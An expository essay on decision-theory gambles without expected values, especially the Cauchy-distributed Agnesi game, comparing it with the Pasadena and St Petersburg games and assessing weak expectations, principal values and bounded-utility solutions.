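# The Agnesi game: a gamble with no expected value

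## Gambles that have no expected value

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. Its central rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing an option with the highest total. This sum has a definite result for nearly every gamble people meet, but not for some, including the Agnesi game, which the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander set out in 2012. The Pasadena game, an older and simpler case, is easier to start with because it needs only a coin and a little arithmetic.

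"Utility" is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. As with temperature, the zero and the unit are conventions, but comparisons of differences are meaningful. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, explains those comparisons through gambles. An outcome is halfway between two others if getting it for sure is exactly as good as a fifty-fifty chance of the two. All payoffs below are in units of utility, not money, so they need no discount for a player who cares less about each additional dollar.

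If a bet on a fair coin gains 2 units of utility on heads and loses 1 on tails, its expected utility is ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½. The order of addition doesn't matter here, but it can when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers, 2014) calls a sum of infinitely many terms well defined if and only if every order of addition gives the same total. That happens exactly when the positive terms, the negative terms, or both have a finite sum.

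The positive terms 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on add up to 4/3, and the negative terms −1/2, −1/8, −1/32 and so on add up to −2/3, so together they total 2/3 in any order. If the positive terms are instead 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on, whose sum grows without limit, and the only negative term is −1/2, the total is plus infinity in any order. But if the positive terms add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity, the total depends on the order of the terms.

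If the individual terms also shrink towards zero, a suitable order will produce any total. To get 100, for example, we can add positive terms until the running total passes 100, then negative terms until it drops below, and repeat. Neither the positive nor the negative terms run out, and every term is eventually used. Because the terms shrink towards zero, the overshoots do too, and the running total converges to 100. This is Riemann's rearrangement theorem.

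### The St Petersburg game

An infinite expectation differs from an undefined one. The standard example of an infinite expectation is the St. Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version in a 1713 letter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, the player receives 2ⁿ. The first outcome has probability 1/2 and pays 2, the second has probability 1/4 and pays 4, and every later outcome also contributes exactly 1 to the sum. The expected utility is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite but well defined because the game has no losses.

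The result is strange because the player gets 4 or less three times in four, yet the rule ranks the game above any fixed payoff. The rule does still give an answer, and Hájek and Nover, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, offer a reason to accept it. A version of the game that ends with nothing if heads has not come up by the tenth toss has an expected utility of 10, and a version that stops at the thousandth toss has an expected utility of 1,000. The full game never pays less than a version that stops, and sometimes pays more, so it must be worth more than every such version, however late it stops.

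One way to rule out such cases is to put a ceiling on utility, which Sprenger and Heesen favour in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*. With both a ceiling and a floor, every gamble has a finite expected utility. Alan Hájek disagreed with this approach in an interview with 80,000 Hours. For other bounded quantities, such as angle or probability, there is an explanation of why they are bounded and where the bound lies, and he sees no comparable explanation for utility. Most work on undefined expectations leaves utility unbounded, and the games below depend on that.

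### The Pasadena game

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in 2004. The coin and the probabilities are the same, but gains now alternate with losses. If the first heads comes on toss n, the payoff is (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/n, so the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and pays the same amount when n is even.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
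| Payoff | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Probability × payoff | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |

The bottom row is the alternating harmonic series. Added from left to right, it converges to the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. But the gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, and the losses alone, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …, each add up to infinity. By the condition above, the game therefore has no expected utility, and 0.69 is only the sum for one ordering of the terms.

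A short calculation shows the effect of adding the terms in another order. We write down the series, and under it the same series with each term halved and zeros placed between the terms. We then add the two column by column.

| | Terms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Toss order | 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7 − 1/8 + … | ln 2 |
| Half of it, spaced out | 0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + 0 − 1/8 + … | ½ ln 2 |
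| Sum of the columns | 1 + 0 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 0 + 1/7 − 1/4 + … | 1½ ln 2 |

Without its zeros, the last line is 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …. This series contains each Pasadena term exactly once, with two gains for every loss, but the total is now 1.5 ln 2, about 1.04. Taking p gains for every q losses gives ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q). One gain to two losses gives about 0.35, one to four gives exactly 0, and one to five gives about −0.11. So whether the gamble looks worth buying or worth paying to avoid depends on the order in which its prizes and penalties are added.

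Nover and Hájek use a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, to argue that the order of the coin tosses does not determine the right order for adding the products. The organisers have written the payoff for each outcome on a separate card. They drop the cards and stack them again in a different order. The game is still the same, because each outcome has the same payoff as before, but adding the products in the order of the stack may give a different sum.

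The game can also be played with a single throw of a dart at a line instead of a sequence of tosses. One segment takes up half the line, another a quarter, another an eighth and so on, and each segment carries the payoff whose probability matches its share of the line. The segments can lie in any order.

### A better game that the theory cannot rank

Nover and Hájek's second game, the Altadena game, is the Pasadena game with 1 added to every payoff, so the payoffs run 3, −1, 11/3, −3, 37/5 and so on. However the coin lands, a player of Altadena ends up exactly one unit better off than a player of Pasadena would have been, so we can see that Altadena is the better choice without knowing what either game is worth. This makes it hard to argue that a theory of rational choice is no worse for leaving some odd gambles without a value.

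Expected utility cannot rank Altadena above Pasadena. Altadena adds 1 to every Pasadena payoff, but its expected gains and expected losses are both still infinite, so it too has no expected utility. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* points out that if an act is permissible whenever no alternative has a higher expected utility, then both games are permissible, and an agent may choose Pasadena over Altadena. Nover and Hájek's main complaint was that decision theory fails to rank the two games even though one is obviously better. Twenty years later, Wilkinson's *Flummoxing expectations* (2024) still opens with this pair as the plainest case of the failure.

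Infinite expectations cause a related problem. Adding 1 to every payoff of the St Petersburg game produces what Mark Colyvan named the Petrograd game. It is better than the original in every outcome, but both games have the same infinite expectation. The expected-value rule can compare them, but it ranks them as equal. Vallentyne and Lauwers point out that an infinite expectation establishes only that a gamble is better than every finite value, so two gambles with infinite expectations need not be equally good.

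Even a small chance of playing the Pasadena game can also make the expected utility of other choices undefined. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the evening will end with a round of the game. A billionth of infinity is still infinity, so the evening's expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, and its expected utility is undefined. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hájek gives the example of choosing between Chinese food and pizza. If the agent gives the Pasadena game any credence at all, even that choice is affected. The solution he mentions is to assign such scenarios a probability of exactly zero, which he admits is dogmatic.

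Alan Baker disputed the diagnosis in *Putting Expectations In Order* (2007). He argues that standard decision theory gives several conflicting verdicts on the Pasadena game, rather than none, because the theory is sensitive to order, as he thinks it should be. The disagreement depends partly on how the standard theory is defined. If the rule is to add up the products, each order of addition yields a verdict and Baker's description fits. If the rule also requires that the order make no difference, the theory gives no verdict on the game.

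The claim that sensitivity to order is a virtue is more substantial and harder to accept. Anyone who holds it must explain what fixes the order when the cards lie scattered on the floor, or when one throw of a dart decides everything. Baker also counts only another gamble, the alternating St Petersburg game, as a genuine paradox. In Goodsell's version, it pays (−2)ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. The products are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, and their running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever, so even privileging an order does not give the game an expected value.

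### Fine's result and the search for new axioms

Terrence Fine showed in 2008 that the preference axioms behind expected utility theory do not determine the value of a gamble when the sum fails. Any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games are consistent with a standard set of these axioms, including values that put Pasadena above Altadena.

Roughly speaking, axioms in the tradition of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern constrain preferences between gambles and mixtures of gambles. The best known, Independence, requires that mixing two gambles in the same proportion with a third leave their ranking unchanged. Such rules tie the value of an ordinary gamble to the utilities of its outcomes. But a mixture of finitely many gambles with finite expectations also has a finite expectation, so it can never be the Pasadena game, and the axioms leave that game's value undetermined.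 Even if Pasadena's value is fixed, the Altadena game's value remains undetermined, because no mixture of Pasadena with ordinary gambles yields Altadena. The axioms even allow the St Petersburg game a value of 5, although the version that stops at the tenth toss is worth 10 and never pays more than the full game.

Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, treat Fine's result as a reductio of the standard theory and call for new axioms, rather than accept that each agent may value the Pasadena game as he or she likes. On the comparison of the two games, they seem clearly right. It is tolerable for the axioms to leave the value of one peculiar gamble open. But they also allow an agent to prefer a gamble that is certain to leave him one unit worse off, which no appeal to taste can excuse.

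An earlier debate about the Pasadena game had already raised the idea of adding axioms. Colyvan argued in 2006 that the question of whether to play is ill-posed. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2006) replied that the question is proper, but that the existing axioms happen to leave it undetermined and further axioms might settle it. In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran (2008) proposed settling it by the average payoff over many plays.

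Any such extension should agree with expected utility wherever expected utility exists. Vallentyne and Lauwers adopt this as a relatively uncontroversial starting point, and they include infinite expectations. But the extension must still be able to rank one infinitely valuable gamble above another, for the reason they give about the St Petersburg game.

It should also respect dominance. In its simplest form, this principle is that one option is better than another if it pays at least as much in every state of the world and more in some. This is enough to rank the Altadena game above the Pasadena game when the same coin tosses determine both payoffs.

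If each game has its own coin, however, then one time in eight the Altadena coin brings a loss of 1 while the Pasadena coin brings a gain of 2, and neither game pays more in every state. Altadena still looks better, and a second form of the principle, stochastic dominance, explains why. It compares the chances of reaching each level of payoff. For instance, the chance of getting at least 3 is 2/3 in the Altadena game and 1/24 in the Pasadena game, and Pasadena doesn't offer the better chance at any level.

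Finally, the value of a gamble should not depend on how we describe it. Shuffling the cards or swapping the coin for a dart should make no difference. Meacham calls the underlying principle Stochastic Equivalence: if two acts have the same probabilities of yielding the same utilities, either both are permissible or neither is. Goodsell assumes this from the start by treating a gamble as just a probability distribution over outcomes.

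Some of these conditions are disputed, though each sounds close to a truism. Meacham defends both stochastic principles but reports that several authors would give them up, partly because Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that Stochastic Equivalence leads to a contradiction when combined with other assumptions that look plausible at first sight. Wilkinson proves that Independence, if it applies to every gamble, conflicts with a group of other conditions that he considers equally plausible when taken together.

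## The Agnesi game and the curve behind it

The coin tosses in the Pasadena game come in an order, and adding the products in that order gives 0.69, which someone could propose as the game's value. The payoffs of the Agnesi game do not form a list, so it has no such order. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) describes it as a gamble that can pay any real number x, positive or negative, with a probability density of 1/(π(1 + x²)). For its origin he refers to *Decision theory meets the Witch of Agnesi* (Alexander 2012) and to the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who analysed this distribution in 1824. Statisticians call it the Cauchy distribution. Its graph is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 0, and the game is named after this curve, which mathematicians call the Witch of Agnesi.

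The curve's height at a point is the chance, per unit of length, that the payoff falls close to that point. At 0 the height is 1/π, or about 0.32, so the chance of a payoff between −0.05 and 0.05 is about 0.32 × 0.1, or 3.2%. The curve is half as high at 1 and about a hundredth as high at 10. If the height were the payoff itself, every payoff would lie between 0 and 0.32, and the game would have an ordinary expected utility.

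### Playing the game with a spinner

A standard construction from probability theory turns the density into a game with a single spin. A pointer stands one unit from an infinite straight wall, which is marked as a number line with 0 directly opposite the pointer. The pointer stops at a random angle θ between −90° and 90°, with every angle equally likely, and the player receives the number it points to, which is tan θ. Numbers to the right of 0 are gains and numbers to the left are losses.

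| Angle to the right | Payoff | Chance of a larger payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 45° | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 80° | 5.67 | 1 in 18 |
| 89° | 57.3 | 1 in 180 |
| 89.9° | 573 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 89.99° | 5,730 | 1 in 18,000 |

The density follows from how far the spot on the wall moves when the pointer turns by a very small angle. Straight ahead, the spot moves a distance equal to the angle in radians. At position x, the wall is farther away and the pointer meets it at a slant, so the spot moves 1 + x² times as far. The angles cover π radians, which gives a probability of 1/π per radian. That probability is spread over a stretch of wall 1 + x² times as long, so the density at x is 1/(π(1 + x²)).

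Half of the angles lie within 45° of straight ahead, so half of all plays pay between −1 and 1. But large payoffs are far more common than under the normal distribution, or bell curve. The chance of winning more than 10 is about 1 in 32, compared with about 1 in 130 billion under a normal distribution that also puts half its payoffs between −1 and 1. For large x, the chance that the Agnesi game pays more than x is close to 1/(πx), so it falls only tenfold each time x grows tenfold.

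### The curve and its name

The curve is much older than its use in probability. Wilkinson credits Pierre de Fermat with the first description in print, around 1659. The construction starts with a circle of diameter 1 and a horizontal line that touches it at its highest point. A second line starts at the lowest point of the circle, crosses the circle at A and meets the horizontal line at N. The point directly below N, at the same height as A, lies on the curve. Rotating the second line about the lowest point of the circle traces the rest.

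This swinging line works like the pointer in the game. If it makes an angle θ with the vertical, it meets the horizontal line at a distance x = tan θ from the top of the circle. The height of A is cos²θ, which equals 1/(1 + x²). At 45°, for example, the point on the curve is one unit to the side and half a unit up. The area under the curve is π, four times the area of the circle, so dividing the height by π makes the total probability 1.

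Maria Gaetana Agnesi included the curve in her *Instituzioni analitiche* of 1748, one of the first full textbooks of calculus. Physics Today's *Maria Gaetana Agnesi* reports that the book appeared in several languages and was used across Europe. She called the curve *versiera*, an Italian name that the mathematician Guido Grandi had derived from the Latin word for a rope that turns a sail. Her English translator, John Colson, mistook the word for *avversiera*, a she-devil or witch, according to Scientific American's *A Few of My Favorite Spaces*. Alexander opens his paper with Agnesi as an example of someone remembered mainly for an eponym she would have disliked. His other example is Joseph-Ignace Guillotin, who opposed the death penalty.

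### Why the game has no expected utility

When payoffs form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum of probabilities times payoffs. For the Agnesi game, we integrate x/(π(1 + x²)) over all real numbers. Gains alone, up to a limit t, contribute ln(1 + t²)/(2π), which is close to (ln t)/π when t is large.

This quantity grows very slowly. Gains up to 10 contribute 0.73, gains up to 100 contribute 1.47, and gains up to 1,000 contribute 2.20. Each further factor of ten adds another 0.73, because payoffs between 100 and 1,000 are ten times as large as payoffs between 10 and 100, but also ten times as rare. The total doesn't reach 10 until we include payoffs of about 44 trillion. Still, it grows without limit, so the expected gains are infinite. The losses mirror the gains, so the expected losses are infinite too. The Cambridge lecture notes *More distributions* write the result as ∞ − ∞, which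 is undefined.

Wilkinson points out that expected value theory therefore cannot compare the game with any fixed payoff, any other gamble, or even itself. For example, it does not rank the game above a guaranteed loss of a million units.

The game has no expected value because the total depends on how we extend the range of payoffs we count. Every gain has a matching loss that is just as likely, so if we count payoffs from −t to t and let t grow, the total is 0 at every step. But other ranges that eventually include every payoff lead to other totals.

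| Range of payoffs | Total as t grows |
|---|---|
| −t to t | 0 |
| −t to 2t | (ln 2)/π, about 0.22 |
| −2t to t | about −0.22 |
| −t to 10t | about 0.73 |
| −t to t² | grows without limit |

If the range runs from −a to b, and a and b are both large, the total is close to (1/π) ln(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of b to a. For a total of 1, b must be about 23 times a. The blog post *The truncated Cauchy paradox* points out that a suitable choice of limits can give any total.

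The difference between the first two ranges persists as t grows, even though payoffs between t and 2t become extremely unlikely. If t is a million, the chance of a payoff in that stretch is about 1 in 6.3 million, but the average payoff within it is about 1.39 million, and the product is 0.22. For a larger t, the chance falls and the payoffs rise by the same factor, so the stretch still contributes 0.22.

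Real spinners have the same problem. Suppose the pointer cannot turn fully parallel to the wall, and stops 1° short on the left and half a degree short on the right. The possible payoffs run from about −57 to 115, and the expected utility is about 0.22. Shrinking both gaps by the same factor brings the device as close as we like to the ideal game, but the expected utility stays at about 0.22. With equal gaps it would be 0. So a player who knows only that both gaps are tiny can say almost nothing about the spinner's expected utility.

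Limits on what each side can pay have a similar effect. If the player can lose at most a million units and win at most two million, and any larger loss or win is paid at the limit, the expected utility is again about 0.22. Swapping the limits makes it about −0.22. Unlike the values of the shortened St Petersburg games, which rise steadily, those of the shortened Agnesi games do not tend towards any one value.

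### The average of many plays

In an ordinary gamble, the average payoff settles near the expected utility as the number of plays grows. If a player wins or loses 1 on each toss of a fair coin, the average over a million tosses has about a 99.7% chance of lying within 0.003 of 0. In the Agnesi game, the average payoff over a million plays is exactly as unpredictable as the payoff from a single play.

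*More distributions* starts the proof with two plays. We find the density of their sum at z by integrating over all the ways of splitting z into a first payoff x and a second payoff z − x. The result is the original curve, twice as wide and half as high. Dividing the sum by two gives the average and returns the curve to its original shape. An average of four plays is the average of two such averages, so it has the same distribution, as do the averages of eight plays, sixteen plays and every later doubling.

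A different method covers every number of plays at once. For a payoff X and any number s, the expected value of cos(sX) always exists, because a cosine stays between −1 and 1. These expected values, taken over all s, completely determine a symmetric distribution. For a sum of independent symmetric payoffs, we get them by multiplying the values for the separate payoffs. For the Agnesi game, the expected value of cos(sX) is e^(−|s|). In an average of n plays, each payoff is divided by n, so its value becomes e^(−|s|/n). Multiplying n of these together gives e^(−|s|) again, so the average of n plays has the same distribution as one play.

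The average of a million plays therefore has a 50% chance of lying outside the range from −1 to 1, as does the average of a billion. More plays normally make an average more stable because gains and losses offset each other and no single play has much influence, but here they also bring more extreme payoffs. In a million plays, the chance that at least one payoff exceeds a million in absolute value is about 47%, and one such payoff moves the average by more than 1. A typical running average drifts towards 0 for a long time, until a single enormous gain or loss pushes it away.

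The median, or middle result, is much more stable. After a million plays it has a more than 99% chance of lying within 0.005 of 0, so a long record of plays shows where the distribution is centred. But the median is a poor measure of what a gamble is worth. If the organisers doubled every gain above 1 and left every other result unchanged, the game would clearly be better for the player, but the median would still be 0.

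### How it differs from the Pasadena game

The organisers of the Pasadena game could write each payoff on a card. That is impossible in the Agnesi game, because each exact payoff has probability zero and there are no separate products of payoff and probability to add. We can still make a list by dividing the payoffs into bands one unit wide. The band from 0 to 1 contributes 0.11 to the expected gains, the band from 1 to 2 adds 0.15, and the band from 2 to 3 adds 0.11. Later bands contribute less and less, but their total is infinite. The bands of losses contribute the same amounts with a minus sign.

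Riemann's theorem then applies as it did to the Pasadena game. Taking p bands of gains for every q bands of losses gives a sum of (1/π) ln(p/q). But the bands are not part of the game's rules, and a single spin does not put them in any order. Baker's defence of sensitivity to order has some appeal for a game of successive coin tosses, but it is hard to see what could support that defence here.

The Agnesi game has a centre of symmetry, which the Pasadena game lacks. If every gain became a loss of the same size and every loss a gain, the probabilities of the payoffs would not change. This suggests an argument that the game is worth 0. If the game has some value v, the reversed game should have the value −v. But both games offer the same chances of the same payoffs, so they should be equally good, which means that v equals −v and must be 0.

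One could resist the argument by denying that gambles with the same chances must be equally good. Vallentyne and Lauwers deny this for a gamble that pays 4 or −4 with a probability of 1/4 each, 8 or −8 with a probability of 1/8 each, and so on. They hold that this gamble and its mirror image are incomparable, and refer to Alexander for related discussion. Their principles do not cover the Agnesi game, because they consider only gambles whose payoffs can be listed. The argument also assumes that the game has a value. Without that assumption, it shows only that no number other than 0 could be the value.

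## Do long-run averages give the game a value?

The symmetry argument shows that no number except 0 could be the value of the Agnesi game, but not that the game has a value. Repeated play might show that it does. Easwaran tried this approach on the Pasadena game, starting from the suggestion that the long-run payout constrains what a single play is worth.

This works for ordinary gambles, because the average payoff settles at the expected utility. But an average can settle in two senses. It converges with probability 1 if, in an endless run of plays, it is certain to eventually stay within any given margin of some number. It converges in probability if the chance of finding it outside any given margin of that number after n plays shrinks to 0 as n grows. The second sense is weaker because it allows the average to leave that margin infinitely many times.

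The Pasadena average converges only in the weaker sense. After a large number of plays, it is very probably close to ln 2, or about 0.69. But Sprenger and Heesen report Easwaran's proof that, with probability 1, the average will reach arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values in an endless run.

The size of single payoffs explains both facts. A payoff larger than n in absolute value on the nth play moves the average by about 1 or more. The chances of this on the first play, the second play and so on add up to infinity, because the expected absolute payoff is infinite. If the plays are independent, such payoffs therefore keep occurring forever, but they become rare. In a million plays, the chance that any payoff exceeds a million in absolute value is about 6%, and in a billion plays, the chance that any exceeds a billion is about 3%.

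The average converges in probability to a number that Easwaran calls the game's weak expectation. Over many plays, a player who pays slightly more than this number per play will very probably end up behind, and one who pays slightly less will very probably end up ahead. He concludes that an agent should also use the weak expectation to value a single play.

This rule values the Pasadena game at 0.69 and the Altadena game at 1.69, so it correctly ranks the Altadena game higher. It also agrees with expected utility wherever expected utility is finite. As Vallentyne and Lauwers point out, it solves the problem of choosing between Chinese food and pizza too. A one in a billion chance of the Pasadena game adds 0.69 billionths of a unit to the value of an evening, instead of making that value undefined.

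### Why the Agnesi game has no weak expectation

A gamble has a finite weak expectation if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must have thin tails, meaning that x times the chance of a payoff larger than x in absolute value goes to 0 as x grows. Second, if we replace every payoff larger than t in absolute value with 0, the expected utility of the resulting gamble must approach a finite limit as t grows. That limit is the weak expectation. Gray and Vogt (2019), in *Means as Improper Integrals*, trace the theorem to Andrey Kolmogorov, who proved it in 1928.

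Thin tails matter because n plays give n opportunities for an extreme payoff. The chance that at least one payoff exceeds n is at most n times the chance that a single payoff does. If that product goes to 0 as n grows, we can almost always treat the n plays as plays of the shortened gamble, whose average is well behaved. If it doesn't, single payoffs keep disturbing the average however long we play.

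For the Pasadena game, the chance of a payoff larger in size than 2ⁿ/n is 1/2ⁿ for every n from 2 upwards. Multiplying this threshold by the chance of exceeding it gives 1/n, which goes to 0 as n grows. For thresholds between two payoff sizes, the product can be nearly twice as large, but it still goes to 0. Cutting the game off after the nth payoff leaves an expected utility of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … ± 1/n, which approaches ln 2.

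The Agnesi game meets the condition on cut-off expectations, since they are all exactly 0. But its tails are not thin. The chance of a payoff larger than x in either direction is close to 2/(πx) when x is large, so x times that chance approaches 2/π, or about 0.64, as x grows.

| Size of payoff, x | x × chance of a larger payoff, Pasadena | x × chance of a larger payoff, Agnesi |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
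| 102.4 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 52,429 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

So the Agnesi game has no weak expectation. This fits the earlier result that the average of any number of plays is exactly as unpredictable as a single payoff.

The failure doesn't depend on a continuum of payoffs. In *Making Do Without Expectations*, Bartha (2016) proved that some gambles like the Pasadena game have no weak expectation either. A coin whose bias changes from toss to toss is enough to produce one. Suppose the chance of heads is 1/2 on the first toss, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The first heads then comes on toss n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). If the player wins n + 1 when n is odd and loses n + 1 when n is even, the products of probability and payoff are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, as in the Pasadena game. But the chance of a payoff larger in size than n + 1 is 1/(n + 1), so the tail product stays at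 about 1. This game therefore has no weak expectation, although the Pasadena game has one and has the same list of products.

Vallentyne and Lauwers extend Easwaran's rule to some gambles whose averages do not converge. They describe a variant of the Pasadena game whose cut-off expectations swing between 0 and 1 forever, and assign it the interval from 0 to 1 as its value. If we apply their definition to the Agnesi game, the interval runs from minus infinity to infinity, so it does not exclude any possible value.

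Easwaran said in 2008 that his method would not cover every game without an expected utility, so Alexander's game does not contradict him. But it limits what weak expectations can achieve, even in everyday choices. An evening with a one in a billion chance of the Agnesi game has a tail product that approaches 0.64 billionths. Because this limit is not 0, the evening has no weak expectation. Weak expectations can therefore settle the choice between Chinese food and pizza only for an agent who is certain never to meet a game with tails this heavy.

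### From many plays to one

Even where a weak expectation exists, it may not tell us what one play is worth. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, used a modified Pasadena game to argue that it can be a very poor measure of a single play's value, and that we should not rely on it without further information.

Suppose the organisers of the Pasadena game add about 105 million units (100 × 2²⁰) to the payoff for a first heads on toss 20 and change nothing else. This raises the weak expectation from 0.69 to 100.69. But the chance that a single play ends on toss 20 is about one in a million, and even in a thousand plays there is a 99.9% chance that the change makes no difference. The average is likely to be near 100.69 only after many millions of plays, so it is of little interest to someone who will play once.

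Ordinary expected utility also gives great weight to rare prizes, as with a lottery ticket. But it doesn't need long runs to justify it, because the axioms in the tradition of von Neumann and Morgenstern apply directly to single choices. Fine's result means that those axioms leave the Pasadena game's value open, so the case for 0.69 depends much more on the step from many plays to one, the step Alexander attacks.

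Sprenger and Heesen object that the argument fails even for long runs. Suppose that after some huge number of plays the average has a 99.9% chance of lying within 0.01 of ln 2. A player who prices the game at ln 2 for this reason is ignoring the other 0.1%. But if she may ignore any outcomes that are improbable enough, she could ignore only the very worst averages by counting them as 0. Losses are then limited but gains are not, and the expected utility is infinite. If she ignores only the very best averages instead, the expected utility is minus infinity.

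They consider the reply that a fair procedure would ignore extreme gains and losses evenly, and answer that this assumes what the argument was meant to establish. A defender of Easwaran could say that nobody has to ignore anything, because a player who overpays will very probably end up behind. That is correct, but a player who cares about utility also cares how far behind or ahead she might be. The average of n Pasadena games has no expected utility, however large n is, so playing more often doesn't remove the original difficulty.

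Vallentyne finds the rule compelling, but Lauwers accepts it only for gambles decided by a single lottery, not for lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries.

### Principal values

A later proposal makes the even treatment of gains and losses explicit and does not use long-run averages. Jeremy Gwiazda had argued in *Orderly Expectations* that adding up the products in the order set by a game's mechanism, such as a sequence of tosses, does not give the correct value. Easwaran responded in *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014) by using the principal value, which is the limit of the expectations we get by cutting a gamble off at −t and t and letting t grow. In effect, he kept the condition on cut-off expectations but dropped the requirement of thin tails.

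The principal value of the Agnesi game is 0. If the organisers add c to every payoff, the principal value becomes c. With a bonus of 10 and a cut-off at 1,000, for example, the expectation is 9.99, slightly less than 10 because the bonus pushes a few gains past the upper limit and brings a few extra losses inside the lower one. This effect disappears as the cut-off t grows. So under this theory, the improved game is worth exactly c more than the original.

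A bonus doesn't always have such a simple effect. One of Gray and Vogt's examples pays 2ⁿ or −2ⁿ, each with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, for every whole number n from 1 upwards. If we cut the game off symmetrically around 0, the limit is 0. If we add 1 to every payoff, the gains become 2ⁿ + 1 and the losses 2ⁿ − 1, so as the cut-off t grows, each loss is included just before the matching gain. The cut-off expectation therefore keeps switching between about 1 and about 0.5 and has no limit. Wilkinson notes that Easwaran applies the theory only to gambles that pass a technical test called stability. The Agnesi game passes because its payoffs are spread out smoothly, and those between t and t + 1 contribute almost nothing to the expectation when t is large.

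It is harder to justify setting the limits at −t and t. For the Pasadena game, using −t and 2t instead would make no difference. The gains between t and 2t contribute at most 2t times the chance of a payoff above t, and with thin tails this goes to 0 as t grows. The same holds for every gamble with a weak expectation and for any fixed ratio between the limits. But in the Agnesi game, the gains between t and 2t contribute about 0.22 however large t is, so the result depends on the choice of limits, and long-run averages don't support choosing symmetric ones.

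Gray and Vogt multiply each payoff by a weight that is close to 1 for moderate payoffs and fades to 0 for extreme ones, instead of cutting payoffs off sharply. They then start the fading at more and more extreme payoffs. They show that this can give the Agnesi game any value if the weights for losses differ suitably from those for gains, so they require the weights to be symmetric.

According to Wilkinson, Alexander had already objected that the symmetric choice is arbitrary, and Easwaran discusses this objection too. Wilkinson faces a similar objection to his own theory, which also treats the two ends of a gamble evenly. He replies that only such a method consistently assigns the value v to a gamble symmetric about v. This is a reasonable defence for the Agnesi game, but it relies on the game's symmetry rather than on long-run averages, which supported the value given to the Pasadena game.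 Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, considers extensions of this kind plausibly true but not fundamental. He thinks they need support from simpler axioms and that the literature has produced no decisive argument for them.

There is also an argument against giving the game any value. In *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, McCutcheon (2018) observes that an agent who puts a value on a gamble with an undefined expectation is open to a Dutch book, a set of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. For the Agnesi game, the trades could go as follows.

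The payoffs between −13.85 and 1 average −1. We can divide the rest into groups that also average −1 by combining each further stretch of gains with a much longer stretch of losses. Suppose a trader pays an agent who values the game at 0 to take it, giving her 0.1 units. The pointer spins, and the trader reveals only which group contains the result. Whichever group it is, the agent now holds an ordinary gamble with an expected utility of −1. She will pay 0.9 to get rid of it, so she loses 0.8 overall wherever the pointer stops.

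The loss is certain, and the agent could foresee it before making the first trade. But this argument may not count specifically against principal values, because McCutcheon shows that an agent who assigns an infinite expectation to a gamble she actually faces is also incoherent over time. Anyone who accepts the standard view that the St Petersburg game has an infinite expectation therefore has a similar problem.

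### Limiting utility instead

Sprenger and Heesen prefer the solution mentioned earlier, a ceiling on utility. They treat the payoffs as money and let each agent have a utility function that always rises with money but stays between a floor and a ceiling. Agents with different utility functions may then put different prices on the same gamble.

Sprenger and Heesen prove that the disagreement disappears in the long run if the game has a weak expectation. As n grows, each agent's price for the average of n plays approaches the weak expectation, so for the Pasadena game all the prices end up near 0.69. Agents can neglect improbable outcomes because their utilities are bounded. If the average has only a one-in-a-million chance of being far from 0.69, those outcomes can change an agent's expected utility by at most a millionth of the distance between her floor and her ceiling. They conclude that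 Easwaran found the right price for the repeated game, but that rational agents may still disagree about a single play.

The theorem does not apply to the Agnesi game, which has no weak expectation. But we can price it for particular agents. Suppose an agent's utility for a payoff of x is arctan x. On the spinner, this utility is the angle at which the pointer stops, so the expected utility of the game is 0.

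If the organisers add c to every payoff, the expected utility becomes arctan(c/2). We can show this by finding how fast the expected utility rises as c grows. The slope of arctan at y is 1/(1 + y²), which is π times the height of the Agnesi curve at y. Averaging this slope over all possible payoffs gives π times the density at c of the sum of two plays. That density curve is twice as wide and half as high as the Agnesi curve, so the average slope is ½/(1 + c²/4), which is the slope of arctan(c/2). A sure payoff of c/2 has the same utility, so the game plus c is worth a sure c/2 to this agent.

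A bonus of 10 on every outcome therefore raises the price by only 5, because it adds very little utility when the payoff is already extreme. An agent whose utility is arctan(x/9) would put the price at 9, and one whose utility is arctan(x/99) would put it at 9.9. The average of n plays has the same distribution as one play, so these prices stay at 5, 9 and 9.9 however large n is.

As the utility function becomes closer to a straight line over a wider range, the price approaches 10, the principal value. But this again depends on treating gains and losses alike. When the limit on gains is twice as far away as the limit on losses, the price of the original game is again about 0.22. With bounded utility, the agent's preferences determine the cut-off, so two rational agents can disagree about it.

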